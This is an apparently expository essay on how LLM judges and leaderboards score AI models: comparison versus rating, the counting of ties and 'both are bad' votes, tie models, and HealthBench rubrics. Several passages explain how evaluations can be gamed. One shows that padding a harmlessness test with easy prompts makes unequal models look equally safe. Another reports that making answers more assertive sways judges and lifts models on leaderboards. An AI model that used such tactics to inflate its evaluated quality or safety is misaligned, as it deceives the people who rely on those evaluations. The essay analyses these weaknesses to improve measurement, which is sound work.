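A large d_k means the judge's verdicts depend only weakly on differences in strength. When two items differ in strength by 1, a judge with d_k = 0.5 has an 88% chance of preferring the stronger one, compared with 62% for a judge with d_k = 2. The computer estimates the strengths and the d_k values together from the comparisons, without human labels.

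The researchers tried this with eight small models as judges. The method's rankings of news summaries and chatbot replies matched people's rankings better than those from an ordinary fit to the judges' probabilities. Judges that produced fewer cycles also received higher reliability estimates, and the correlation was strong.

A judge can still be consistent and wrong, since one that always prefers the longer answer will produce no cycles. Pokharel and colleagues give the example of a judge that invents a random order on each run and follows it perfectly. In their tests on services for homeless people and on emergency patients, Llama produced the fewest cycles, while Qwen's rankings changed least from run to run. A judge-aware fit may also underweight a judge who applies a sound criterion that the others ignore, such as safety, because the fit can't distinguish a minority view from noise.

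### Why average ratings cannot cycle

If A has a higher average rating than B, and B has a higher one than C, then A must have a higher one than C, even when comparisons of the same answers run in a circle. The table gives each model a rating from 1 to 7 for each of the three kinds of request, preserving the judge's original order of the models for each kind.

| Kind of request | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
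| Programming | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Medical questions | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Letters | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Average | 4.7 | 5.7 | 5.3 |

B now comes first, C second and A last. The averages break the circle by using the size of each difference, which a simple vote leaves out. A's medical answers are the worst of the three, and they are also very bad. However, the cycle returns if evaluators compare the same ratings prompt by prompt and count the wins.

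The averages conceal the conflict in a different way. They assume that a point gained on letters makes up for a point lost on medical questions, which the judge never said. They also depend on how low the judge's lowest rating is. If A's medical answers had received a 4 instead of a 1, they would still have come last, but A would have tied with B for first. A's average of 4.7 is above the middle of the scale even though its medical answers got the lowest possible rating.

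## What does a tie mean, and how should it be counted?

Many of the contradictions in judges' preferences involve ties. Counting a tie as half a win for each model treats the two answers as equally good, but judges also call ties for other reasons. Leaving ties out instead of counting them as half a win can turn a 3-point Elo lead into a 122-point lead.

Suppose two assistants answer a request for a bathroom mould cleaner, and their answers tie. The judge may find them equally good because both recommend something safe that works, or reject both because they recommend mixing bleach and vinegar. The judge may also miss a small difference, perhaps that only one answer gives the right time to leave the cleaner on the tiles, or may know too little chemistry to decide and prefer a tie to a guess. Evaluators can also record a tie that the judge never called, as Brocai and Becker did when verdicts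 changed with the order of the texts.

On harmlessness, most pairs tie because both answers are harmless. If model A is harmful on 2% of prompts and model B on 1%, and they fail independently, both answers are harmless on 97% of prompts, exactly one is harmful on 3%, and both are harmful on 0.02%. If the harm rates are instead 60% and 42.6%, the models tie on 48.5% of prompts, and both answers are harmful in slightly more than half of those ties.

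Evaluators can't tell from the number of ties whether the tied answers were harmless or harmful. Over 10,000 prompts, harm rates of 2% for A and 1% for B produce on average 198 wins for B, 98 wins for A and 9,704 ties. Harm rates of 99% and 98% produce the same totals, but nearly all the ties are between harmful answers. If judges recorded whether each tie was between two harmless answers or two harmful ones, evaluators could calculate A's harm rate by adding the harmful ties to B's wins and dividing by the number of prompts.

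### Half a win or no vote

With a tie counted as half a win, B's win rate depends only on the difference between the two harm rates, *a* for model A and *b* for model B. Dropping ties changes what the win rate measures. If the models fail independently, B wins with probability a(1 − b) and A wins with probability b(1 − a). Dividing one by the other gives B's odds of winning a comparison that doesn't end in a tie:

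odds for B = [a/(1 − a)] / [b/(1 − b)]

This is an odds ratio, A's odds of giving a harmful answer divided by B's. For harm rates of 2% and 1%, it is 0.0204/0.0101, or 2.02, so B gets 66.9% of the remaining votes. The table shows B's win rate under both rules, with its lead in Elo points in brackets. The last row uses the harm rates that Dai and colleagues measured for Alpaca-7B and Beaver-v3.

| A's harm rate | B's harm rate | Share of ties | B's win rate, ties as half | B's win rate without ties |
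|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 97.0% | 50.5% (3) | 66.9% (122) |
| 60% | 59% | 51.8% | 50.5% (3) | 51.0% (7) |
| 60% | 42.6% | 48.5% | 58.7% (61) | 66.9% (122) |
| 53.1% | 2.5% | 47.1% | 75.3% (194) | 97.8% (661) |

Both rules are valid, but they suit different purposes. A company choosing between A and B needs the difference in harm rates. A developer who wants to know whether a new training method has roughly halved the harm rate will learn more from the odds ratio. But the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the harm rates only when both rates are low. In the third row, the odds ratio is 2.02, although A is harmful only 1.4 times as often as B.

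Adding prompts on which neither model is harmful pulls the win rate toward 50% if ties count as half a win, but doesn't change it if ties are dropped. Suppose A is harmful on 10% of 1,000 red-team prompts and B on 5%. B's win rate is 52.5% with ties as half and 67.9% without them. If the evaluators add 9,000 ordinary prompts on which neither model is ever harmful, the first figure falls to 50.25% and the second stays at 67.9%. A developer could make two models look almost equally safe by padding the test with easy prompts and counting ties as half. Dropping ties prevents this, but the win rate then doesn't show how rarely the models differ.

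Real models probably fail on the same prompts more often than chance would produce, because some prompts are much more likely than others to provoke a harmful answer. When ties are dropped, this overlap raises the safer model's win rate. For example, if A's harm rate is 2% and B's is 1%, and A also fails on half of the prompts where B does, B wins 75% of the remaining votes instead of the 66.9% it would win if failures overlapped only by chance.

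A 122-point lead and a 3-point lead are equally strong evidence if both come from the same votes. With these harm rates and independent failures, a test of 1,000 prompts would produce about 20 wins for B and 10 for A. If the models were equally harmful, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 10% of the time, whichever rule the evaluators use to report it.

The two rules require different error estimates. The usual formula for wins and losses would give B's half-tie win rate a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, but the true figure is about 0.27 points. It is smaller because 970 of the 1,000 comparisons are ties that each count as exactly one half, so the scores vary much less than they would if every comparison were a win or a loss. Resampling the comparisons, with ties included, gives the smaller figure.

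Dropping ties also makes the Bradley-Terry model fit better, at least under the simple rule that a judge prefers the harmless answer. Odds ratios multiply along a chain of models, so if all failures are independent, a single set of strengths fits every pair exactly. This isn't true of win rates that count a tie as half a win. With harm rates of 60%, 30% and 0%, the second model wins 65% against the first, and the third wins 65% against the second. From these results, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the third wins 77.5% against the first, but it wins 80%, a small case of soft intransitivity caused by the counting rule.

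### Giving ties their own probability

Evaluators can avoid choosing between these rules by using a statistical model that predicts ties as a separate result. P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper published one in 1967, and Roger Davidson published another in 1970. Both add one number to the Bradley-Terry model to control how common ties are. In the formulas, γ_i stands for e^(s_i), so γ_i/γ_j is model *i*'s odds of beating model *j* when ties are impossible.

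In the Rao-Kupper model, an answer has to be better by a certain margin before the judge will choose it:

P(i beats j) = γ_i / (γ_i + θγ_j)

P(tie) = (θ² − 1)γ_iγ_j / [(γ_i + θγ_j)(γ_j + θγ_i)]

The number θ is at least 1 and sets the margin. At θ = 1 there are no ties, and the formula is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

The Davidson model makes a tie more likely the closer the two strengths are, without assuming a margin:

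P(i beats j) = γ_i / (γ_i + γ_j + ν√(γ_iγ_j))

P(tie) = ν√(γ_iγ_j) / (γ_i + γ_j + ν√(γ_iγ_j))

Here ν is zero or more, and zero again means no ties.

With θ = 2 in Rao-Kupper or ν = 1 in Davidson, two equally strong models each win a third of comparisons and tie on the other third. If one model's γ is four times the other's, a lead of 241 Elo points, Rao-Kupper predicts that the stronger model wins 67%, loses 11% and ties 22%. Davidson predicts 57% wins, 14% losses and 29% ties. Davidson keeps the ratio of wins to losses at 4 to 1, as in Bradley-Terry, while the margin in Rao-Kupper raises it to 6 to 1.

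The Rao-Kupper model describes a judge who can't distinguish answers of nearly equal quality. Such a judge may tie A with B and B with C but not A with C. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (Huang, Sun and Yang, 2026) treats this pattern as a contradiction. Before ranking the AI models, its method rewords each prompt several times and discards versions that produce too many contradictions or true cycles. This may remove a judge's mistakes, but also sound verdicts on answers that differ only slightly.

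They also call counting each tie as half a win a heuristic, and consider an explicit model of ties more natural. An explicit model may not predict votes any better, however. *Polyrating* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) compared several formulas on Chatbot Arena votes, fitting each to some of the votes and testing it on others. Davidson and plain Bradley-Terry with half-ties performed almost identically, and Rao-Kupper did worse than both. A simpler formula, in which the win rate rises linearly with the difference in ratings, did slightly worse than the top two. On a test with right and wrong answers, this linear formula would recover the differences in accuracy exactly, but not the accuracies themselves.

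Dekoninck and colleagues split each predicted tie probability equally between the two models before scoring the prediction. Their test therefore measured how well each formula predicted wins, with ties counted as half a win, and not how well it predicted which battles would end in a tie.

The similarity between Davidson and Bradley-Terry also has a mathematical cause. In a Davidson fit, each tie contributes the square root of γ_iγ_j to the numerator of the likelihood, as half a win for each model would. If every pair of models is compared equally often, both methods therefore rank the models by wins plus half of ties.

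The Davidson model and Bradley-Terry with half-ties can still give leads of different sizes. When Davidson is fit to two models, the lead depends only on the ratio of wins to losses. If model A has a harm rate of 2% and model B has a rate of 1%, with independent failures, Davidson gives B a lead of 122 Elo points, while Bradley-Terry with half-ties gives 3. This difference could matter more on a harmlessness test than on Chatbot Arena, where ties are less common.

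Neither tie model suits such a test well, because both make the frequency of ties depend only on the gap in strength. The pair with harm rates of 2% and 1% has the same ratio of wins to losses as the pair with rates of 60% and 42.6%, but the first ties on 97% of prompts and the second on 48.5%. The Davidson model would need a ν of about 70 for the safer pair and about 2 for the other. A leaderboard that included both pairs and used a single ν would predict too few ties between the safer models, too many between the others, or both.

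### Which requests end in a tie?

In sequential Elo, a tie moves points from the higher-rated model to the lower-rated one. This makes sense if a tie is evidence that the models are equally good, but not if the request was so easy that any model could answer it.

Tang and colleagues tested the effect of these updates on three sets of Arena votes. One had 106,000 battles among 55 text models, another had 24,000 among 13 models that search the web, and the third had 30,000 among 17 models that handle images. Between 30% and 40% of the battles were draws. Four rating systems predicted whether each battle would be a win, a loss or a draw, then updated the ratings with the actual result. The researchers repeated the test without updating the ratings after draws, but still had the systems predict draws.

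Ignoring draws in the updates improved accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and rating system. The average relative gain was 3.0% for Elo and 1.1% for Bradley-Terry, with smaller gains for Glicko-2 and TrueSkill. The absolute gains are small. For example, Bradley-Terry's accuracy on the web-search battles rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Leaving out the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the gains didn't come from having fewer updates.

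To find out what draws had in common, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rate the requests in 3,000 text battles from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely for the easiest requests and 1.35 times as likely for the most objective ones. If 35% of battles usually ended in a draw, 48% of those with the easiest requests would. Easy requests may produce more draws because both models succeed, and objective ones because both give the same answer.

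If ties also often came from both responses failing, they should be more common for very hard requests. Tang and colleagues found no significant increase for these requests, though their sample of 3,000 may have been too small to detect one.

The rating gap between two models had little effect on how often they drew. Draws were noticeably rarer only in the tenth of battles with the widest gaps, with risk ratios between 0.89 and 0.96. The researchers conclude that draws depend more on the request than on the models being equal. The evidence about requests is useful, but the weak effect of rating gaps supports this conclusion less than it seems to. If evenly matched models draw 35% of the time, the Davidson model predicts that models 200 Elo points apart will draw 31.5% of the time, a risk ratio of 0.90. So even if draws depended entirely on how close the models were in strength, their frequency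 would change little across ordinary rating gaps.

The study predicted how users would vote and didn't label any answer as harmful or harmless. Many red-team prompts may be easy in a similar sense, because any well-trained model handles them safely, but ignoring ties on these prompts would discard most of the evidence that the models are safe. If two models had harm rates of 2% and 1%, it would discard 97% of the comparisons. These ties provide little evidence about which model is safer, so leaving them out may be reasonable when the only goal is a ranking. To estimate a harm rate, evaluators need to keep the ties and know how many were pairs of harmless answers.

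### How to count "both are bad"

Chatbot Arena voters can choose "both are bad" instead of an ordinary tie, but researchers can lose this distinction when they prepare the data. Moondra and colleagues excluded "both are bad" votes and counted ordinary ties as half a win for each model. Tang and colleagues' analysis has only one category of draw. If researchers put "both are bad" votes into such a category and count every draw as half a win, a model gets the same credit when both answers are bad as when both are good.

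The choice of how to count ties can reverse a ranking. In an invented example, models C and D are each compared 100 times with the same reference model, and the only ties are "both are bad" votes.

| | Won | Lost | Both are bad | Win rate, counted as half | Win rate, excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 50 | 30 | 20 | 60% | 62.5% |
| D | 59 | 37 | 4 | 61% | 61.5% |

D leads if evaluators count a "both are bad" vote as half a win. C leads if they exclude these votes, although voters chose "both are bad" five times as often in C's comparisons with the reference model as in D's. Evaluators could instead count each such vote as a loss for both models, which would give C 50% and D 59%. But a model's win rate and its opponent's would then no longer add up to 100%, so an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit couldn't use them. Publishing the number of "both are bad" votes beside each win rate would at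 least show readers the failures that the score leaves out.

Even a separate count of "both are bad" votes doesn't measure harm. A voter may choose that option because both answers are dangerous, or because both contain a mistake or refuse a reasonable request. In Pasch's study of Arena votes, ethical refusals ended in ties more often than ordinary answers did. If some of those ties came from voters who disliked two refusals, those voters were rejecting answers that would count as harmless under a safety label.

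Chatbot Arena's first leaderboard left out ties. By 2024, according to Dekoninck and colleagues, Arena counted a tie as half a win. Arena now publishes its ranking code so that outsiders can audit the leaderboard, and LMArena says this code produces all the rankings on the site. The accompanying sample program loads a public set of votes and passes them to the ranking code without first removing "both are bad" votes. It doesn't show whether the ranking code then excludes these votes or counts them as half a win, so it doesn't establish how Arena treats them today.

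Since May 2026, Arena has added battles from chats with a single model, and in these it counts only votes for A or B. If it still counts a tie in an ordinary battle as half a win for each model, its scores combine two measures that can differ widely. Suppose A beats B in 40 of 100 battles, loses 20 and ties 40. A leads by 70 Elo points if ties count as half a win and by 120 if they are left out, so its lead in the combined scores would depend partly on how many votes came from each kind of battle.

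## Do judges do better when they compare or when they rate?

When a language model has to say which of two answers is better, it nearly always names a winner, but when it rates the same two answers separately, it often gives them the same number. Researchers can find out which format produces better verdicts by having one judge use both on the same answers. They turn the ratings into verdicts by counting the higher-rated answer as the winner and equal ratings as a tie. Then they check both sets of verdicts against a source of truth, usually people's opinions.

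### Finding the better text

Several of these tests favour comparison. In *QuRating*, Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) ranked 10 documents by writing style, then had GPT-3.5 rate each one from 1 to 10 and, separately, compare all 45 pairs. Agreement with their own ranking (Kendall's τ) was .79 for comparison and .61 for rating. Leaving ties aside, comparison put about 5 pairs in the wrong order and rating about 9. The test was very small, GPT-3.5 is long outdated, and the aim was to select training text, not to evaluate assistants.

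Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Human Judgement*, ran a larger test on news summaries and stories that people had already rated for qualities such as coherence and fluency. They used four judges, from the small Llama 2 7B to GPT-4 Turbo. Their comparison method, PAIRS, sorts texts by merging short ranked lists, and explores more than one order when the judge's preference is uncertain. Across 44 combinations of judge and quality, comparison matched people's ratings better in 37, rating did better in 6, and the two tied in one. With GPT-4 Turbo, the average correlation with people's ratings was about .07 higher for comparison than for rating.

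Two of the six exceptions concerned the consistency of summaries. People had given 86.7% of those summaries the top score, so in most pairs neither summary was better.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, studied judges that pick which answer to show the user when an AI system writes several answers to the same request. For 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts with four answers each, GPT-5 rated every answer from 0 to 100. Landesberg treated reference scores supplied with the data as the truth, though they are only a proxy for quality.

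GPT-5 used only about 20 different numbers and gave identical ratings in 67% of the pairs, while the reference scores tied in only 16%. Choosing the answer with the highest rating captured 21% of the improvement that a perfect judge would have achieved over a random choice. But the loss depends heavily on the judge. On 500 of the prompts, the figure was 69% with GPT-5.2 and 19% with Llama 3.3 70B.

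Landesberg then had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs in both formats.

| | Ties | Correct when not tied | Correct, ties as half | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 59.8% | 75.2% | 60.5% | 21.1% |
| Comparison | 3.9% | 81.1% | 80.6% | 61.2% |

Most of comparison's advantage came from pairs in which GPT-5 had rated both answers equally. In 3,662 of those pairs, the reference scores favoured one answer, and GPT-5 picked it 78.5% of the time when comparing the two directly. Its accuracy ranged from 66% for pairs with similar reference scores to 94% for pairs with very different ones. The overall figures are somewhat inflated for both formats, because 500 of the 7,000 pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer.

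Comparison did worse than rating in a stricter test, in which the judge compared all four answers to a prompt with one another. GPT-5 captured 69% of the possible improvement by comparing and 80% by rating. GPT-4.1 mini captured 12% by comparing and 26% by rating. Comparing also required the judge to process more than twice as much text. These tests covered only 40 and 100 prompts. GPT-5's ratings captured 80% here but 21% in the main test, so these results aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

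*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found judges more reliable when they compared than when they rated, meaning that their results would change less if the measurement were repeated. On a scale from 0 to 1, its cautious lower estimates of reliability were 0.934 and 0.824 for comparison. Ratings could reach at most 0.600 to 0.798, however many test items they covered. But replacing a general rating prompt with the one from MT-Bench raised that limit from 0.623 to 0.798, so a poor result for rating may partly reflect a poor prompt. Comparison also introduced a position bias larger than the typical difference between models, which evaluators have to remove by balancing the order of the answers.

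### When the worse answer sounds better

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested how easily style sways a judge in each format. They had four open models judge answers from MT-Bench and recorded which of two answers each judge preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions not to change the facts or correct mistakes.

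When the judges compared the answers again, about 35% of their verdicts switched to the rewritten answer. When they rated the answers from 1 to 7, only 9% of verdicts switched. Every judge was more easily swayed when comparing than when rating, for every kind of rewriting. These figures count all switches from a judge's own earlier verdict, including any that corrected a wrong one.

In another test, the researchers used 400 prompts that each came with three formatting rules, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. The judges had to consider only these rules, which a program could check. When two answers followed all three rules and differed only in style, the correct verdict was a tie. Ratings tied in 85% to 93% of these cases, depending on the judge. Comparisons produced a tie in only 2% to 7%, even though the prompt allowed ties.

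A developer could use this weakness to climb a leaderboard. Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models on MT-Bench more assertive and recalculated the Elo scores. The models rose sharply in the ranking based on comparisons but less in the one based on ratings.

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) measured judges' accuracy in *The Comparative Trap* by checking their verdicts against human preferences. They used 1,131 human judgments of ordinary answers from MT-Bench and 319 adversarial pairs from the LLMBar test set. In the adversarial pairs, the worse answer looks good but doesn't follow the instruction. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

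| Judge | Adversarial: rating | Adversarial: comparison | Ordinary: rating | Ordinary: comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 51.6 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 61.7 | 67.2 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 54.6 | 67.9 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 52.3 | 69.4 |

The judges did better by rating on the adversarial pairs and by comparing on the ordinary ones. GPT-3.5 did worse than random guessing when it compared the adversarial pairs. For GPT-4o, the strongest judge, the two formats differed by only six pairs out of 319, which could easily be chance. Rating's advantage may therefore mainly reflect a weakness of older or smaller judges, though four models are too few to establish a trend.

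The judges often noticed the flaw and chose the flawed answer anyway. Jeong and colleagues read the judges' explanations for 100 wrong comparisons and found that 64 accurately described what was wrong with the worse answer. They then had the judge assess each answer on its own and use those notes to compare the two. This raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on the adversarial pairs from 36% to 54% and GPT-4o mini's from 68% to 78%. Writing the same kind of notes with both answers in view helped these two judges much less. Seeing the answers side by side seems to distort how such judges weigh a flaw, even when they recognize it.

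### Are ratings robust or only coarse?

A rating on a seven-point scale can stay the same when an answer's style changes simply because the scale is too coarse to register small changes of any kind. Suppose a judge's impressions of two answers differ by 0.2 of a point, and the judge rounds each impression to a whole number. If the impressions are equally likely to fall anywhere between whole numbers, the ratings will tie 80% of the time, whether the difference comes from a clearer explanation or a more confident tone. A comparison could reveal the difference every time. Tie rates of 85% to 93% could therefore mean only that the judges' impressions differed by about a tenth of a point.

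Ties may also explain part of the contrast between 35% and 9%. If ratings tied on 60% of the MT-Bench pairs, as they did in Landesberg's matched test, and the researchers counted those ties as unchanged verdicts, all the switches came from the other 40%. The rate among those pairs would be 22%, closer to the 35% for comparison.

But coarseness can't explain everything. If it were the only difference between the formats, rating would turn some wrong verdicts into ties, but not into right ones. On the adversarial pairs, Jeong and colleagues largely avoided ties by weighting each possible rating by the probability the judge gave it, which produces fractions, and rating still did better than comparison. On the ordinary pairs they used the judge's whole-number ratings, so ties probably account for part of comparison's lead there.

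Tripathi and colleagues also tested whether ratings show real differences in quality. They paired an answer that followed all three formatting rules with one that broke one, two or three of them. Judges usually identified the better answer whether they compared or rated, especially when the other answer broke several rules. When the researchers then made the worse answer more assertive, comparison became much less accurate, particularly if that answer broke only one or two rules. Rating stayed about as accurate as before because the scores reflected the broken rules rather than the change of tone.

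This test scores only rule-following, so a broken rule is a large difference, and the results don't show how ratings handle small improvements. Landesberg's results are a better guide there, and they are much less favourable to rating. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) interprets a tie between equivalent answers as showing that the judge has ignored an irrelevant feature, and a tie between answers of different quality as showing that it has lost the ability to distinguish them. This interpretation fits both studies, and it means that evaluators can't tell whether a high tie rate is good or bad without knowing how different the answers were.

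In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini judged pairs of strong answers to 29 tasks, comparing each pair 50 times and rating each answer 50 times. The average ratings of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 with one judge and 0.36 with the other. Yet on about half of the tasks, repeated comparisons gave the same verdict 97% of the time.

The ratings suggest that small differences between the answers did exist, at least in the judges' view, although Yagubyan concludes that comparison exaggerates differences that don't exist. Repeated ratings of the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so with 50 ratings of each answer, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.1. The observed gaps were two to four times as large. A single rating, with a margin of error of 1.2 points either way, would almost never reveal gaps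 this small. The study had no outside source of truth, so we can't tell whether the judges had detected quality or style.

Comparisons were not always stable either. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's usual verdict on the same pair, and each judge exceeded 20% on 8 of the 29 tasks. Turning off randomness in the judges' output reduced the average to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini.

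### A good order with the wrong pass mark

Ratings can rank texts sensibly and still be too high to support a pass/fail decision. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) had GPT-4o mini judge 232 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. They treated the human reviewers' average score for each paper as the correct one. The model read only titles and abstracts, and either rated each paper from 1 to 10 or compared it with about ten others. Huang and Zhou converted the comparisons into Elo scores, then rescaled them so that the lowest was 1 and the highest 10.

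Both formats ordered the papers about equally well, with correlations of 0.42 for rating and 0.41 for comparison. But with a pass mark of 6, rating rejected 4.3% of the papers that human reviewers had scored below 6, while comparison rejected 66.4%. The ratings were on average 2.1 points too high, and 97% of them fell between 6 and 8.

Huang and Zhou separated how each format ranked the papers from where it set the pass mark. They used all 11,513 submissions that had reviewer scores and moved each format's pass mark, which doesn't change the ranking, until it rejected 59.5% of the papers, the share actually rejected. The table shows Cohen's κ, which measures agreement with the reviewers' decisions beyond chance, where 0 means none and 1 means perfect agreement.

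| | Pass mark of 6 | Pass mark moved to match |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | 0.004 | 0.112 |
| Comparison | 0.076 | 0.079 |

After this recalibration, comparison lost its advantage. Rating did slightly better and used about a quarter as many calls to the judge. Neither format was good enough to use for these decisions, because rejecting every paper would have been at least as accurate.

Stretching the Elo scores to run from 1 to 10 also helped the comparison method at the original pass mark. The worst paper always gets a 1 and the best a 10, so some papers would have failed even if all 11,513 had been excellent.

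Evaluators should also give both formats the same number of calls to the judge. When Huang and Zhou averaged five ratings per paper, which took as many calls as the comparisons on the 232 papers, the correlation for rating rose to 0.48. Averaging reduces noise and also makes a coarse scale finer. In Landesberg's study, averaging five ratings per answer reduced the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%.

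Recalibration alone can't break such ties, because it gives equal ratings the same new value. Landesberg found that recalibration improved the correlation with the reference scores by about 23% but did not help five judges choose the best answer. It is still useful for pass/fail decisions.

Which format does better also depends on what the judgments are checked against. For 126 of the papers, Huang and Zhou also checked how well each format predicted later citations, and comparison did better than rating (0.31 versus 0.24). With two other judges, different methods did best.

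### People as judges, and harmlessness as the criterion

None of the tests that checked both formats against a source of truth used human judges or assessed harmlessness, so their results may not carry over to a red-team test with human raters. Wettig and colleagues cite research in psychology and education that suggests people are more consistent, and agree more with each other, when they compare than when they rate. Tripathi and colleagues cite a study by Bansal and colleagues in which ratings and rankings implied inconsistent preferences, for both people and language models. Neither finding shows which format is more accurate.

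People call ties much more often than these language models do. In the Arena votes that Tang and colleagues studied, 30% to 40% of battles ended in a tie, compared with 4% of GPT-5's comparisons in Landesberg's test. Comparing answers therefore doesn't always make judges reluctant to call a tie, although the two studies also used different answers.

Instructions can also discourage ties. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in several languages, told its human raters to choose "both are equal" only if necessary, for example when both answers were useless or the rater couldn't assess them. If both answers were good, raters had to pick the better one. Under these rules, a tie is more likely to mean two bad answers than two equally good ones.

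The closest evidence on harmlessness comes from *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for the models that score answers during training. A language model rated each answer separately. On pairs where three people had all preferred the same answer, its ratings matched their choice 97.6% of the time for harmlessness and 84.7% for helpfulness. Ratings can therefore recover people's clear preferences about harm. But unanimous cases are probably the easiest, and this check didn't include a judge that compared the same answers.

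### When small differences matter

Judges who compare answers notice small differences, including irrelevant ones. Comparison therefore works best when the answers differ slightly in the quality being tested and in little else, or when evaluators have controlled for style. If judges don't need to separate close answers, rating is safer when many answers are equally good by the chosen criterion or when a worse answer may be better presented.

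Harmlessness tests of fairly safe models often fall into the second group. In the earlier example, model A has a harm rate of 2% and model B has a harm rate of 1%, and both answers are harmless on 97% of prompts. If the judge calls a tie on only 5% of the pairs where both answers are harmless or both are harmful, and prefers A's more assertive style in 60% of the rest of those pairs, A's win rate is 59%. This puts A 61 Elo points ahead on harmlessness, although it gives twice as many harmful answers as B.

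A judge who rated every harmless answer 7 and every harmful one 1 would instead give B, the safer model, a higher average than A, 6.94 to 6.88. The gap is small because both models are rarely harmful.

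## Do absolute ratings keep the same meaning?

Unlike a win rate, a harmlessness average of 6.94 out of 7 can measure how harmless an assistant is, but only if a 7 means the same thing across raters and over time. How far that holds depends on the kind of rating.

A holistic mark, such as 7 out of 10, rates an answer as a whole against a standard that exists mainly in the judge's head. A rubric score is narrower, and other people can check it, because it depends on whether the answer contains listed items whose values were set beforehand. A harm rate is the share of a model's answers that counted as harmful. To interpret it, a reader needs to know what counted as harmful, which prompts the model received and how the developer had set the model up.

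### How HealthBench scores an answer

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, uses rubrics to test how well models handle 5,000 conversations about health. OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, and a language model decides whether an answer meets each criterion.

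*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) explains how HealthBench scores an answer. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and an answer meets a negative criterion by doing something wrong. The score is the sum of the points for all the criteria the answer meets, divided by the total positive points available. According to the paper, a negative result then becomes zero.

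In one of their examples, a patient with haemophilia is bleeding into a joint, and their blood pressure keeps falling despite treatment with clotting factor. The user doesn't know what to do next.

| Criterion | Points | Did the answer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for emergency help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes |
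| Mentions giving fluids to support blood pressure | +7 | Yes |
| Recommends clotting factor and gives a specific dose | +8 | No |

The answer gets 7 − 10 = −3 points out of 25, or −12%, which becomes 0%. If it had opened with the call for emergency help, it would have scored 17 out of 25, or 68%. If it had mentioned emergency help only near the end, it would have scored 28%. An answer that recommended fluids and the right dose but never mentioned emergency help would have scored nearly as much, 20%, although the omission could be fatal.

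A HealthBench score is a share of the available points, not the chance that an answer is safe. An average over many conversations can also hide the worst answers. The survey reports that models' worst-case performance on HealthBench was a third lower than their average.

OpenAI also released data for checking the language model that does the grading. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which uses HealthBench's method to assess Google's AI-written medical summaries, describes 29,511 answers that physicians graded against 34 shared criteria. The data include 60,896 physician grades, about two per answer, so evaluators can measure how often a model agrees with physicians on whether an answer meets a criterion. But a model can apply a rubric as physicians would even if the rubric is flawed.

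Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, looked for such flaws in HealthBench Professional, a later test with 525 conversations and 1,135 criteria. Some criteria bundle several requirements. If a criterion gives 9 points for mentioning at least one of three warning signs, an answer that mentions one gets all 9. Splitting the criterion into three worth 3 points each lowers that answer's score to 3. If the original criterion instead requires all three signs, splitting it raises the score of an answer that mentions two from 0 to 6.

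Dixit and Hosseini split the bundled criteria in this way and had the same language model grade the same answers again. In conversations with an "at least one" criterion, scores fell by 8.4 points out of 100 with one grader and by 15.9 with another. In conversations with an "all of" criterion, scores rose by 18.9 points. When the researchers split every bundle and compared six models using the same grader, average scores fell by 0.6 to 2.9 points, but the ranking stayed the same. On MentalHealthBench, where more of the bundled criteria are penalties, splitting them mostly raised scores.

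Neither version of the rubric is necessarily the right one. Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that a physician may have meant that any one warning sign is enough. The experiment shows that a model's percentage depends partly on how the rubric's writers divided the points, even when the answers and the grader stay the same.

A rubric also can't penalize an error that nobody thought to list. When five language models checked the HealthBench Professional rubrics, a majority found that 89% lacked a criterion that the conversation called for. This figure is uncertain because the models disagreed widely about which rubrics and criteria had flaws. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tested whether medical rubrics could distinguish original answers from versions with made-up content. It found that HealthBench rubrics with more criteria did better at first, but the improvement levelled off. Additional criteria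 help only if they cover the errors that models make.

### What a harm rate in a system card covers

Developers usually report harmlessness in system cards as the share of harmful requests that a model handles safely. *Section 8*, an independent summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the model's harmless response rate as 97.84%, compared with 99.27% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The newer model therefore gave harmful answers about three times as often on this test (2.16% versus 0.73%).

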